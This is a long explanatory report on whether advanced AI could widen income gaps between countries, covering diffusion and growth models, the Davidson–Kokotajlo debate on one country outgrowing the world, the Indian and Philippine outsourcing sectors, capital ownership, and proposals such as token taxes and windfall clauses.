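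Profits go to the owners of chips and models, who also decide which customers to serve when capacity is short. If AI takes over much of the work that people now do for wages, owning chips and models will matter far more than hosting them, and owners could extend their lead by reinvesting in more hardware. Owners don't have to live near the machines. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which is twice the size of Saudi Arabia's main one, could earn Norwegians a good income from AI through shares in American companies even if every chip were in Texas. Kyrgyzstan has no such fund, so hosting data centres that run on its cheap hydropower would not bring its people much of this income.

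Ordinary users can get most of the gains from AI, such as better lessons, medical advice and weather forecasts, through access alone. Center for Global Development's *Developing Countries Can't Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* argues that indebted governments have little money for AI industrial policy but can still make it easier for businesses to use AI. Users still need some infrastructure, and Aykut, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Data Center and AI Investment Landscape in EMDEs*, list reliable electricity, fast connections and data centres among the conditions for taking part. A poor country worried about losing access would probably do better to buy enough chips to run an open model in its hospitals and government offices than to try to become a computing exporter.

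## Would a lead between regions fade or grow?

A region that gets the best AI first, or owns most of it, starts with a lead over the others. Economists mostly expect such leads to fade as other regions copy the technology. Some researchers on advanced AI think a lead in AI could instead keep growing by itself until no other region can catch up. Both sides rely mostly on growth models, and to a lesser extent on the history of earlier technologies.

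### Why leads usually fade

Inventing a product takes years of failed attempts, and whoever copies it can skip most of them. Engineers can take apart a new machine, read a published paper or hire someone who worked on the original. A country that is behind therefore has a chance to grow faster than the leader, as Japan and China did in the twentieth century.

Capital should also help poorer countries catch up. An extra sewing machine adds much more to a workshop that has none than to one that has nine, so investors should earn more in poor countries. Patel, Sandefur and Subramanian (2026) recall in *Research: We Were Wrong About Convergence* that the economist Robert Solow's 1956 growth model implied that poorer countries would grow faster than rich ones, with capital flowing from rich to poor and narrowing the gap. In practice, incomes diverged for most of the two centuries after 1800, and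 the catch-up since the 1990s has been slow.

Leads in AI itself have shrunk quickly at times. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which argues against giving up regulation for the sake of a national lead, cites Stanford's AI Index, in which the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Such scores can exaggerate convergence, because two models that answer nearly every question correctly will have similar scores even if one is much more capable. According to Ahmed, Chinese models may have been as much as nine months behind by 2026, so the gap may not have kept closing.

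Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, puts diffusion into an equation. The paper asks whether rival powers could agree to pause AI development, and for that it needs a model of how a follower catches up:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

Here δ is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. Gan sets it at about 0.106, so that a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped advancing. The follower at first gets 81 percent of its progress from diffusion, but that figure follows from the chosen settings and nobody has measured it.

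Diffusion weakens as the follower gets closer, because there is less left to copy. If the follower does no research of its own and the leader advances at a steady pace, the gap widens until the follower copies as much each month as the leader adds, and then stays constant. With Gan's δ, the follower ends up a little over nine months behind.

Now suppose AI makes the leader a hundred times as fast. If δ stays the same, the follower is still nine months behind, but the leader makes a hundred times as much progress in those nine months. If δ also rises a hundredfold, the gap in capability doesn't change, and the follower is only about three days behind. Much of the disagreement about AI leads is about which of these cases is closer to the truth.

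### How long "temporary" might last

In the IMF working paper *AI and Economic Divergence in Asia*, Che, Xin and Yoshida (2026) model Asian economies that trade and borrow on world markets. They find that AI could cause a temporary but potentially long-lasting divergence between countries. In their model, well-prepared advanced economies adopt AI early and grow faster at once. Emerging and developing economies adopt it late, and their growth suffers at first because capital becomes more expensive. The early adopters' heavy investment probably pushes up interest rates for everyone, so the capital markets that were supposed to help poor countries may initially hurt them.

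In this model, reforms that improve productivity and skills bring adoption forward and make the eventual gains larger. Catching up doesn't help everyone in a country, though. Che and colleagues expect highly skilled workers and older households that own assets to gain most, while younger people who live on wages fall behind them.

Cerutti and colleagues projected a lasting gap even for well-prepared poor countries. The divergence could still be temporary if catching up takes several decades.

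History suggests that a lead could last for decades. In *Relative Development and the Intelligence Divide*, Imam and Temple (2026) sorted countries into four groups by their position relative to the United States and followed their moves between groups over 1,097 five-year periods. On average, a country needed 16 years to leave the bottom group for capital per worker, 32 years for education and skills, and 44 years for productivity, which measures how much a country produces with the capital and skills it has. Leaving the bottom productivity group took an average of 79 years for countries with below-median skills and 28 years for the others. This doesn't prove that schooling causes the difference, since countries with good schools also tend to have better-run companies and governments.

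Imam and Temple use tractors and mobile phones to show why some technologies catch on more easily than others. Early tractors in sub-Saharan Africa often stood idle because fuel, credit and repair shops were scarce. Mobile phones spread fast among fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala, who used them to compare prices in several markets before deciding where to land their catch. The phones solved a problem the fishermen had and needed little else to be useful. AI that helps an untrained mechanic repair a pump would be like the phone. AI that mainly makes software engineers more productive would do more for countries that already have many of them.

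Low wages would add to the delay because, as Allen argued about the spinning jenny, a machine is worth adopting only where it costs less than the labor it replaces. *Catchup growth technical note*, from the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), uses the same logic in a growth model. If the hourly cost of a machine halves every two years, it falls below a wage of $2 almost eight years after it falls below $30. The note's central guess for automating the US economy is 15 years, and in its model a fully automated economy grows by about 18 percent a year. At that rate, an eight-year delay would multiply an existing income gap by almost four.

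### When workers are no longer scarce

Full automation could also remove one of the forces that close gaps between regions, which is that growth slows as a rich country accumulates machines. In a workshop with too few workers, a tenth sewing machine adds little because nobody is free to operate it. A robot needs no operator, so the tenth may add as much as the first, and a rich country's growth need not slow as it accumulates more of them.

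Suppose machines worth $2 produce $1 of output a year, the ratio Coefficient Giving uses as an illustration. A country that reinvests half its output and loses 7 percent of its machines to wear each year would grow by 18 percent a year (0.5 × 0.5 − 0.07). A country with the same rate of wear that reinvests only a fifth would grow by 3 percent. Both could keep growing at these rates, and the gap would widen every year, until land, energy or materials ran short.

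Cheap labour would no longer attract foreign investors to the slower country, which according to *Capital in the 22nd Century* would remove developing countries' main source of catch-up growth. Investors could still build robot factories there for the cheap land or power, but the profits would belong to whoever owned the robots.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

In the tentative essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on explosive growth, asks whether the leader in AI could come to produce more than 99 percent of the world's output. That would be one route to a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defined as a lead sufficient "to achieve complete world domination". A country that outgrew everyone else would not have to attack anybody. Davidson sets aside whether rivals would use force to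 stop it.

When two countries grow at the same constant rate, the ratio between their economies never changes. Davidson's argument is that AGI would make the growth rate itself rise with output. Today a country cannot quickly turn extra income into extra workers. With AGI and robots it can, and the new workers produce more income, which buys still more workers. If two countries do this separately, without trading or copying, each follows the same formula:

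*Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*)

*Y*₀ is a country's starting output, *t* is time in years, and *k* measures how strongly output feeds back into growth. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. The table uses *k* = 0.01 and starting outputs of 2 and 1.

| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 |
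| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 |

The formula makes the larger economy infinite in year 50, so it can only describe growth before some physical limit sets in. The smaller economy almost doubles in the first 49 years, but by then it produces under 2 percent of the combined output.

### Trade, supply chains and copying

Davidson then considers four objections to this simple case, the first of which is trade. Countries that trade freely grow more or less as one economy, so growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. The United States has about a quarter of world output, and if it cut itself off, other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest.

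Davidson thinks the AI leader might come to produce more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during industrialisation, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. (Multiplying the current US share of 25 percent by eight would give 200 percent, so he is presumably multiplying the odds, from 1:3 to 8:3, which gives a share of 73 percent.) The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

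The second objection is that no country can make everything it needs. Without ASML, for example, America would have to reinvent the company's lithography machines. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut everyone's output to a third of its previous level. But if the leader had more than half of world output before, it would still have more than half afterwards, and an economy that doubles every year would make up the loss in less than two years. The leader could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get favourable terms.

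Davidson finds the third objection, diffusion, much harder to answer. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. When OpenAI announced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, even the graph in the announcement made similar systems easier to build. Rivals can train their models on the answers of any system they can pay to use, and they can buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

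American companies would have a strong incentive to let this happen. AI that can design a better robot is worth most when combined with factories, machines and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Several American firms might compete to advise the same German manufacturer, which would then build the robots in Germany, where the government could tax them and other engineers could study them. To prevent this, Washington would have to ban its own companies from making some of the most profitable sales in history, which would make Americans poorer in the short run. Davidson can imagine a small group doing that after seizing power, but he considers it more likely that the United States and its allies would try to outgrow authoritarian countries by extending their current limits on chip exports.

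The last objection is that a group that outgrows the rest could later split in the same way. If 51 people out of 100 band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can do the same to the remaining 25, and anyone who foresees this may refuse to join the 51. Davidson doubts that this would stop a bloc united by ideology, or a single country whose government could prevent a breakaway.

He tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a large and well-coordinated effort to stop others from copying. He doesn't know whether any country would make that effort or whether it would succeed.

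### Making a lead permanent in space

A lead that comes only from better technology should end eventually. Once the leader approaches the limits of what technology can do, it slows down, and others can catch up by copying. Davidson points out that the leader could keep its lead by taking resources that nobody owns yet. Only about a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is still unclaimed. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system, its rivals could later match its technology and still have only a tenth of the solar system's energy.

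This argument is a better explanation of how a lead might last than of how it might arise. A country with 60 percent of world output might get only 60 percent of the new resources, especially if others realised what was at stake. It would get more if the first to arrive could keep everyone else out, but Davidson leaves open whether that is possible.

### Would technology stop leaking?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that even gradual progress could give one side a decisive lead. He thinks Davidson expects too much diffusion, because people leak, spy and reverse-engineer products at human speed. If AI sped up the leader's progress a hundredfold, a German engineer would still need months to work out how a new robot functions, and by then the robot would be obsolete. In Gan's equation, this would raise the leader's pace without raising δ.

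Kokotajlo expects δ to fall. Once AI systems do the research, there may be no human employees who know the secrets, so rivals would have nobody to bribe or hire away. A developer with better AI should also be better at keeping hackers out.

Davidson replied that the German engineer would have AI too. Someone copying a technology starts with more clues than its inventor did, so AI that makes invention a hundred times faster should speed up copying at least as much. He also doubts that spying matters much compared with ordinary selling and publishing.

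Their exchange then turned to how good the German engineer's AI would be. Kokotajlo assumes that one country has superintelligence for some months before anyone else does. Davidson accepts that a six-month lag might be too much to overcome while AI is rapidly improving its own software. But he expects that phase to end and other countries to then get AI of similar quality. They would still have time to catch up if filling the world with robots and factories took many more years. Kokotajlo expects the two phases to overlap, so that the leader is far into its industrial expansion before its rivals have comparable AI.

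Kokotajlo's point about human speed is persuasive when applied to countries without good AI of their own, but weaker for a rival like China, which has its own frontier developers and could use its AI for copying.

### RAND's model of decisive economic advantage

In Sytsma's model, copying narrows the leader's advantage while self-reinforcement widens it. The leader has a decisive economic advantage when economic feedback keeps widening the gap until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance. This doesn't require the leader to be able to conquer anyone, and even a small lead can start the process if the feedback is strong enough.

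The model tracks three gaps between a leader and a follower: in the quality of their AI (technology), in how widely their economies use it (deployment), and in the computing capacity available to run it (hardware). While hardware is plentiful, and once any initial head start has faded, the first two change as follows:

change in technology gap = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

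A negative λx means the follower catches up by copying. At −0.14, for example, the technology gap would halve about every five years if nothing else affected it. A positive λx means better AI speeds up AI research so much that the gap widens on its own. λz is the corresponding rate for the deployment gap, and it is always negative in the model. β measures how much a country learns from using AI widely, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use.

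If λx is positive, the gap always grows. But it can also grow when both λs are negative, provided that

β × ρ > λx × λz

Sytsma calls this the development flywheel. In one of his examples, β and ρ are both 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. The product of β and ρ is 0.81 and the product of the λs is 0.04, so the lead grows. The follower copies quickly, but the leader learns from its customers even faster. In another example, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. The product of β and ρ is then 0.005 and the product of the λs is 0.0625, so the lead fades.

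A shortage of hardware slows the leader, because it cannot deploy more AI than its chips can run. But the leader can spend part of its extra income on more chips, run more AI, learn from it, and earn still more. If the leader reinvests enough, the shortage protects its lead, since the poorer follower cannot afford to keep up. Sytsma calls this the hardware-reinvestment loop.

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges. Each gave the leader a head start of 3 to 24 months and then ran for 20 years. Investment responded quickly to new opportunities in half of the runs and slowly in the other half. The table gives the percentage of runs with each outcome for the shortest and longest head starts.

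| Head start | Investment response | Gap fades | Gap grows, but to less than 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slow | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

A longer head start makes extreme gaps more common but hardly changes how often the gap fades. Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had self-reinforcing technology (a positive λx). Nearly all the rest came from the hardware-reinvestment loop, and only two came from the flywheel alone.

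Sytsma also let the follower take countermeasures once the leader was five times as rich. The strongest policy limited the leader's access to advanced computing and slowed its building of new hardware. It prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing technology, but in only 12 percent of those with it. Acting earlier raised that 12 percent to only about a quarter. A real follower would also need something to withhold, such as ASML's machines or China's minerals, and most countries have nothing comparable.

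### How much do the simulations prove?

The percentages in the table depend on the ranges that Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, which means about five in eight draws assumed self-reinforcing technology, though nobody has shown that self-reinforcement is more likely than not. In this model, every run with self-reinforcing technology diverges.

His upper limit for λx also assumes part of the answer. To get it, he supposed that automating AI research makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for technology across the economy, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can. The last figure is a guess about diffusion, which is what Davidson and Kokotajlo disagree about.

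The published counts allow a rough correction. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs would have had a positive λx, meaning that technology reinforces itself, and 1,942 of these (78 percent) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the remaining 1,500 or so (about 5 percent) did. Someone who accepts the rest of the model but gives self-reinforcing technology a 10 percent chance would therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13 percent. If they gave it a 50 percent chance, the result would be about 42 percent.

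The other ranges favour divergence too. β and ρ each run from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the product of two negative λs is at most 0.108. Most draws therefore satisfy the flywheel condition even when technology leaks to the follower, although Sytsma acknowledges there is no evidence on how large β and ρ would be.

In many of the diverging runs, the gap is still small after 20 years. The diverging runs that don't reach a hundredfold gap end with the leader, on average, only 1.3 times as rich as the follower. Few people would call that lead decisive, though it would still be growing.

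The model also keeps the strength of each feedback constant. Copying may become more rewarding as the gap widens, and Sytsma accepts that this could turn endless divergence into a very large but finite gap. The model also assumes that the two blocs don't trade goods or services, so the follower cannot rent the leader's AI or make the leader's robots under licence. This excludes the main channel in Davidson's diffusion objection. Such trade might help the follower by giving it better technology, or hurt it by discouraging it from developing its own.

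The model has only two blocs, so it fits a pair like the United States and China better than a pair like the United States and Bolivia. It also assumes that AI can do any job a person can and always does what its operators intend.

The model's logic is still useful despite these criticisms. Copying does not guarantee that a lead will fade, because other feedbacks can widen the lead faster than copying narrows it. But without self-reinforcing technology, extreme gaps are rare in the model, even though its settings favour them.

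### What would tell the two sides apart?

The most important disagreement is about how fast AI can improve itself. In an earlier study, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Sytsma (2025) compared economies where AI agents do research on their own with economies where AI remains a tool. Growth was at least 25 percentage points higher by 2045 if agents made up 90 percent or more of the research workforce, but partial automation added much less. If AI does nearly all of a laboratory's research and progress keeps accelerating, Kokotajlo's view is more likely to be right, but if progress stalls while everyone waits for experiments or new chips, rivals have time to copy the leader.

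Leakage is easier to measure, but a lag in months can mislead. If the leader's progress becomes twice as fast and its nearest rival stays nine months behind, the gap in capability doubles. For diffusion to keep that gap constant, the lag would have to fall to four and a half months. Observers should therefore track the leader's speed as well as the lag.

Physical bottlenecks matter because software can improve much faster than factories can multiply. Davidson illustrates this by asking whether one company could outgrow the world. If it had $1 trillion of machines that could double their own number every month, it would have $512 trillion of them after nine months, more than the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. But he estimates that doubling would take about a year just after AGI arrives, so nine doublings would take nine years, and others could copy the machines in that time.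 (He later thought a faster doubling time more plausible, because the company would first have improved its AI further.) A chip factory now takes 2.5 to 6.5 years to build, according to figures Sytsma uses. If AI cut that to a few months, a brief lead would be much more dangerous.

The disagreement also depends on whether governments would block profitable trade for years. The US government restored foreign access to Anthropic's models less than three weeks after cutting it off in June 2026, which suggests that such restrictions may not last, but that order was not meant to help the US grow faster than other countries. A better test would be whether a ban lasts through several years of lobbying by the companies losing money from it, and whether allies with their own chip industries also enforce it.

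These signs all concern the few countries that can build or copy frontier AI. A lead could fade among them within a few years but last for generations over other countries. For the poorest countries, a better sign would be whether they begin to leave the bottom productivity group sooner than the 79 years that Imam and Temple found for countries with low skills.

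## Could countries without advanced AI become poorer than they are now?

People in some countries might be able to buy less than they can today, even though a country can fall behind others without becoming poorer. Economic models rarely predict such a loss, because a country that AI bypasses could in principle carry on as it does now. To become poorer, it would have to lose income it already has, such as its export sales, its investment or the money its emigrants send home.

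The case that countries without advanced AI could become poorer than they are now rests mainly on one growth model and on expert judgement. Early evidence comes from India and the Philippines, which sell office work to richer countries.

### How robots abroad can shrink a poor economy

*Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (Alonso, Berg and colleagues, 2020) models a rich and a poor region that at first differ only in productivity. The rich region gets more output from the same workers and machines, and its income per person is 15 times as high, about the ratio between the United States and low-income countries. Both regions can use "robots", the paper's word for any technology, including AI, that replaces workers. Savings can move between the regions, but workers cannot. Alonso and colleagues published the model in the *Journal of Monetary Economics* in 2022.

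Higher productivity means higher wages, so a robot saves its owner more money in the rich region:

robots per worker in the rich region ÷ robots per worker in the poor region = (rich wage ÷ poor wage)^σ

Here σ measures how easily robots replace workers. If wages are ten times as high in the rich region as in the poor one, the rich region uses ten times as many robots per worker when σ is 1, and a thousand times as many when σ is 3.

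Robots then become twice as productive everywhere over four years. The rich region gains far more because it uses more of them. With σ at 3, its output eventually rises by about 39 percent. Robots work better alongside more buildings and ordinary machines, so the rich region needs a great deal of investment. Savers in the poor region send their money there, and the poor region's ordinary capital, output and wages fall. In time, enough capital builds up that output in both regions is higher than at the start.

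The savers gain from this because they now own claims on foreign robots and earn interest on them. People who live only on wages have no such income. The poor region's government could stop money from leaving. In the model, this prevents most of the fall in output but also eliminates nearly all of the long-run gain in consumption.

### When the loss is permanent

A second version of the model has two goods and two kinds of workers. Robots replace unskilled workers and make skilled ones more valuable. Only 2 percent of workers in the poor region are skilled, compared with 30 percent in the rich one, so the poor region specialises in the good that needs more unskilled labour. Robots make that good cheaper, which lowers the price of the region's exports relative to its imports (its terms of trade).

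Suppose a country sells 100 shirts at $10 each and buys a tractor for $1,000. Robots abroad then push the price of a shirt down to $6, while the price of a tractor stays the same. The country now needs to sell 167 shirts to buy the tractor, and its terms of trade have fallen by 40 percent. It could use robots too, but they would have to raise its shirt output by two-thirds to make up the loss. If exports were a fifth of its economy and it sold as many shirts as before, the fall in price would cost it 8 percent of its income.

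In the model, the poor region has too few robots for improvements in them to offset the lower price. It invests less, and its output falls permanently if σ is high enough.

Both results depend on how easily robots replace workers, which is measured by σ. The temporary fall appears when σ is 3. Alonso and colleagues collected data on industrial robots that suggest a value between 1.5 and 3, but they describe this as a rough guide because countries with high wages differ in many other ways.

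The permanent loss also depends on which workers robots replace. Alonso and colleagues note in a footnote that if robots replaced skilled workers instead, the price of the poor region's exports would rise. Today's AI is much better at office work than at sewing shirts, so for now it may help countries that export clothes or coffee and import professional services, though cheap, dexterous robots could reverse that later.

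### Factories, migrants and debts

Automation could also prevent other countries from catching up through exports the way Japan, South Korea and China did. In the model, some production of the labour-intensive good moves to the rich region, much as factories might return from Bangladesh to the United States. But the model treats all production as equally good for growth. People learn skills in export factories that they later use elsewhere, so losing a factory could do more harm than the model predicts.

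A country that never had the factories loses only the chance to get them, but that loss can still make people poorer if the population grows faster than output. If output grows by 1 percent a year and population by 2.5 percent, income per person falls by about 1.5 percent a year. Alonso and colleagues worry about this in Africa, which they expect to supply more than half of the growth in the world's labour force by 2030.

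Countries could also lose income if AI automates the jobs their emigrants do abroad. If automation in Russia cut the money that Tajik migrants send home by a third, their families would lose income worth about 12 percent of Tajikistan's GDP, even if nobody in Tajikistan used AI.

Indebted governments could suffer even earlier. If investors expect AI to bring rapid growth, they may demand higher interest rates before the growth arrives. A government that owes 80 percent of GDP would eventually pay an extra 2.4 percent of GDP a year if its interest rate rose by 3 percentage points. A country bypassed by the growth would have to pay this extra interest without the added income. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) finds little sign so far in real interest rates (rates after inflation) that markets expect such growth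 soon.

### India and the Philippines in 2026

If AI is already making poorer countries' exports less valuable, the effect should appear first in software and call centres. Reuters' *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (2026) reports that clients of Indian IT companies are demanding steep price cuts, and that the companies increasingly charge for results instead of hours worked. According to webindia123's *AI-led price deflation to drag Indian IT revenue by 3-4% in FY27* (2026), the investment bank Nomura expects AI-driven price falls to cut these companies' revenue by 3 to 4 percent in the year to March 2027, though the pressure could begin to ease within two or three quarters.

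This resembles the falling shirt price, but a lower price doesn't always mean a lower income. If AI lets an Indian engineer finish a job in half the time, the company can charge less and take on more jobs. India's total technology exports grew by 13 percent, to $264 billion, in the year to March 2026, according to Business Standard's *India's software services exports boom leaves IT companies behind* (2026). This doesn't conflict with Nomura's forecast, which covers the following year.

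The rating agency Crisil expects India's IT services industry to grow slowly for two years, and blames cautious clients and geopolitical uncertainty as well as AI, according to IANS's *India's IT services sector growth to remain muted in 2 fiscals* (2026). Crisil says these pressures are deepening a slowdown that has already lasted four years.

Outsourcing in the Philippines employed about 1.9 million people and earned $40 billion in 2025. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the industry's association cut its jobs forecast for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The low end would be fewer jobs than in 2025. Yet *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift* (Quiambao, 2026) reports that the association expects revenue of $43.3 to $50.5 billion in 2028. Even the low end would exceed 2025 revenue, at least before adjusting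 for inflation.

The economist JC Punongbayan points out in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) that the old target would have required jobs to grow by 9.6 percent a year, so the cut partly corrects an overambitious plan. American proposals to discourage offshoring call centres may also be holding back hiring. However, official totals can understate job losses because Philippine employers may put workers on unpaid "floating status" for up to six months instead of dismissing them. Ammachchi cites allegations that one American company did this to at least 1,500 people.

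This is fairly good evidence that AI is pushing down prices for outsourced office work, but weak evidence that it is destroying jobs overall. Neither country's industry has shrunk yet. Most of the figures come from forecasts or industry totals, and nobody knows how many people the companies would have hired without AI.

A collapse in outsourcing would impoverish a whole country only if the damage spread to the rest of the economy. The Philippine economy is roughly twelve times as large as its outsourcing industry's revenue. Losing half of that revenue would directly cost about 4 percent of GDP, not much less than a normal year's growth. The total loss would be larger, because call-centre workers' wages also support shops, landlords and relatives.

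### What the IMF's scenario exercise found

In December 2025, the IMF and the University of Virginia asked about 50 IMF staff, economists and AI experts to imagine the effects of much stronger AI in two scenarios. (An appendix to the report lists about 30 staff and 15 outsiders.) Both scenarios assumed that AI would match human experts within five years and that robots would follow by the early 2030s, but they differed in how fast people adopted the technology. Six groups first discussed what would happen if policies stayed the same, then how governments might respond. Barhoumi and colleagues published the results in April 2026.

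| | Baseline diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Slow and uneven because of regulation, public resistance and poor infrastructure | Fast, with few restrictions and a few dominant AI companies |
| Growth in poorer countries | Smaller gains than in rich countries | Smaller gains than in rich countries, although world growth is higher |
| Trade and investment | Depend on each country's labour rules, energy policy and attitudes to AI | Factories return to rich countries, and capital leaves places without reliable power or clear rules |
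| Migration | Some displaced workers move to countries that have not yet automated their jobs | Rich countries need fewer migrants and have more reason to shut them out |
| Public finances | Gradual but persistent pressure | Tax revenue from wages shrinks, with the worst problems in countries that buy AI instead of producing it |

Participants thus expected poorer countries as a group to grow under both scenarios. Some of these countries could still become poorer, and earlier in the workshop participants had raised the possibility of "a persistent cycle of industrial decline" in countries that cannot attract investment.

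The exercise records the judgement of participants who were asked to explore challenging possibilities and gave no probabilities or estimates of income. Apart from the IMF itself, the institutions listed are in North America or Britain, so people with first-hand knowledge of particular poor economies may have had little input.

### Why poorer countries might gain anyway

AI can make imports cheaper as well as exports. If the shirt in the earlier example falls to $6 but the tractor falls to $500, the country needs only about 83 shirts to buy the tractor and is better off. A country loses through trade only if the price of its exports falls faster than the price of its imports. Free or cheap AI advice on crops, illness and repairs would also help, even in countries where nobody can build a frontier model. Cerutti and colleagues modelled the effects of modest AI and found that even low-income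 countries ended up better off.

Demand for physical work could also rise at first. A study by Konrad Körding and Ioana Marinescu, which Barhoumi and colleagues summarise, divides the economy into work that people can do on a screen and work they must do in person. As AI takes over screen work, people move into physical jobs. Wages may rise while AI makes the economy more productive, then fall if too many people move into physical work without more tools and buildings to use.

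A richer world would need more copper, lithium and land as well. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel are sceptical that this would help poor countries catch up, because natural resources earn only about 5 percent of world income. But that share could still keep poor countries from becoming poorer than they are now. If world output grew tenfold and the share stayed the same, resource owners would earn the equivalent of half of today's world income. Those owners may live in other countries, however. Foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources, for example.

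The countries with the most to lose are therefore probably those that depend heavily on selling labour, through factories, call centres or emigration, and have few resources to sell instead. Large foreign debts would make their position worse. The poorest farming economies probably have less to lose.

### Who owns the machines

Full automation would be a greater threat, because wages could stop being most people's main income. Trammell and Patel argue that once machines can do all work, nearly all income will go to the owners of capital. Most people own little capital. Milanovic and Ranaldi (2026), in *Capitalization of the World*, found that 27 percent of the world's population received more than $100 a year from interest, dividends, rents and private pensions in 2020, up from 12 percent in 2000. The other 73 percent had almost no such income.

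The economist Brian Albrecht replies in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) that labour's share of income will approach zero only in extreme cases, where either machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task or capital keeps growing without limit relative to labour. Scarce land or energy could stop that growth. Rapid progress could too, because investors must keep replacing obsolete AI hardware. Albrecht thinks capital could take perhaps 50 to 70 percent of income for a long time while people still earn wages. He notes that Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, reached much the same conclusion.

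Workers can earn more even as labour's share of output falls. If output grows tenfold while that share falls from 60 to 10 percent, workers' total income still rises by two-thirds. But wages would collapse if machines became both perfect substitutes for workers and very cheap, because no employer would pay a person more than a machine costs for the same work.

Foreign ownership creates another danger, one that does not show up in GDP figures. The table gives figures, in billions of dollars, for a hypothetical country as foreign companies automate its economy.

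| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 |
| Profits of local owners | 30 | 36 |
| Profits of foreign owners | 10 | 144 |
| GDP | 100 | 200 |
| Income of residents | 90 | 56 |

A country's GDP could double while its residents' income falls by 38 percent, if enough of the profits go to foreigners. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* notes that inequality among the country's own people would be the same if those profits went instead to AI systems that control their own wealth.

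### Sharing the gains across borders

The invented country could solve its problem by taxing the foreign owners' profits at 25 percent, which would raise $36 billion and leave residents slightly better off than before automation. But the owners might build their next factory somewhere else. Trammell and Patel expect automation to make this easier, since a robot factory doesn't need skilled workers nearby. They also point out that fast growth lets investors shift their capital abroad faster. If investors earn 100 percent a year and reinvest all their earnings in a country with lower taxes, that country can have twice as much of their capital as the higher-tax country after one year.

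They therefore favour a worldwide progressive tax on capital, but consider redistribution between countries even more utopian. Albrecht objects that taxing capital while people still work would discourage investment and so reduce wages. This objection is strongest in poor countries, where workers have the fewest machines.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a token tax, a percentage added to the price of tokens, the small units of text that AI companies usually use to measure usage. A 10 percent tax would raise ten cents on a dollar's worth of AI. Governments would collect the tax where people use AI, so a country without data centres or AI companies would still receive revenue. Cloud companies would check the token counts. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that AI superpowers might veto the tax, and that models people run on their own computers are an unsolved problem.

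A token tax would raise little in countries that use little AI, even if they lose jobs to AI used elsewhere. If an American bank replaced its call centre in Manila with a chatbot for American customers, the United States would collect any token tax, while the Philippines would lose the wages and receive none of the revenue.

Windfall sharing would avoid this problem because it doesn't depend on where people use AI. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits, such as those above 1 percent of world output. Companies may find this easy to promise while such profits seem unlikely. It would be harder to make them pay later, when they may be more powerful than the governments or courts that would have to enforce the promise.

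If rich countries became much richer, even ordinary foreign aid could keep many other countries from becoming poorer than they are now. Rich countries now give about 0.3 percent of their national income. If their economies grew tenfold and they kept giving the same share, aid would grow tenfold too. But Alonso and colleagues consider large-scale redistribution much less plausible between countries than within them. Voters who had just lost their jobs to AI might also want the money spent at home.

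## Could AI-rich enclaves last beside stagnating territory?

A transformed region could be as small as one campus or city where AI does most of the work, next to land where people live much as they do now. Nobody has built a fully automated city, so the evidence comes from older economic zones, from oil fields, and from current projects in Honduras and the United Arab Emirates.

### Zones, charter cities and network states

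A special economic zone is an area where a government applies different business rules from those in the rest of the country, usually lower taxes and simpler customs. UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body, counted nearly 5,400 of them in 2019.

A charter city has its own legal system. In the version economist Paul Romer proposed in 2009, a poor country sets aside empty land, a trusted foreign government such as Canada's guarantees the rules, and people move in only if they like the terms. Most later projects have used a private company instead of a foreign government.

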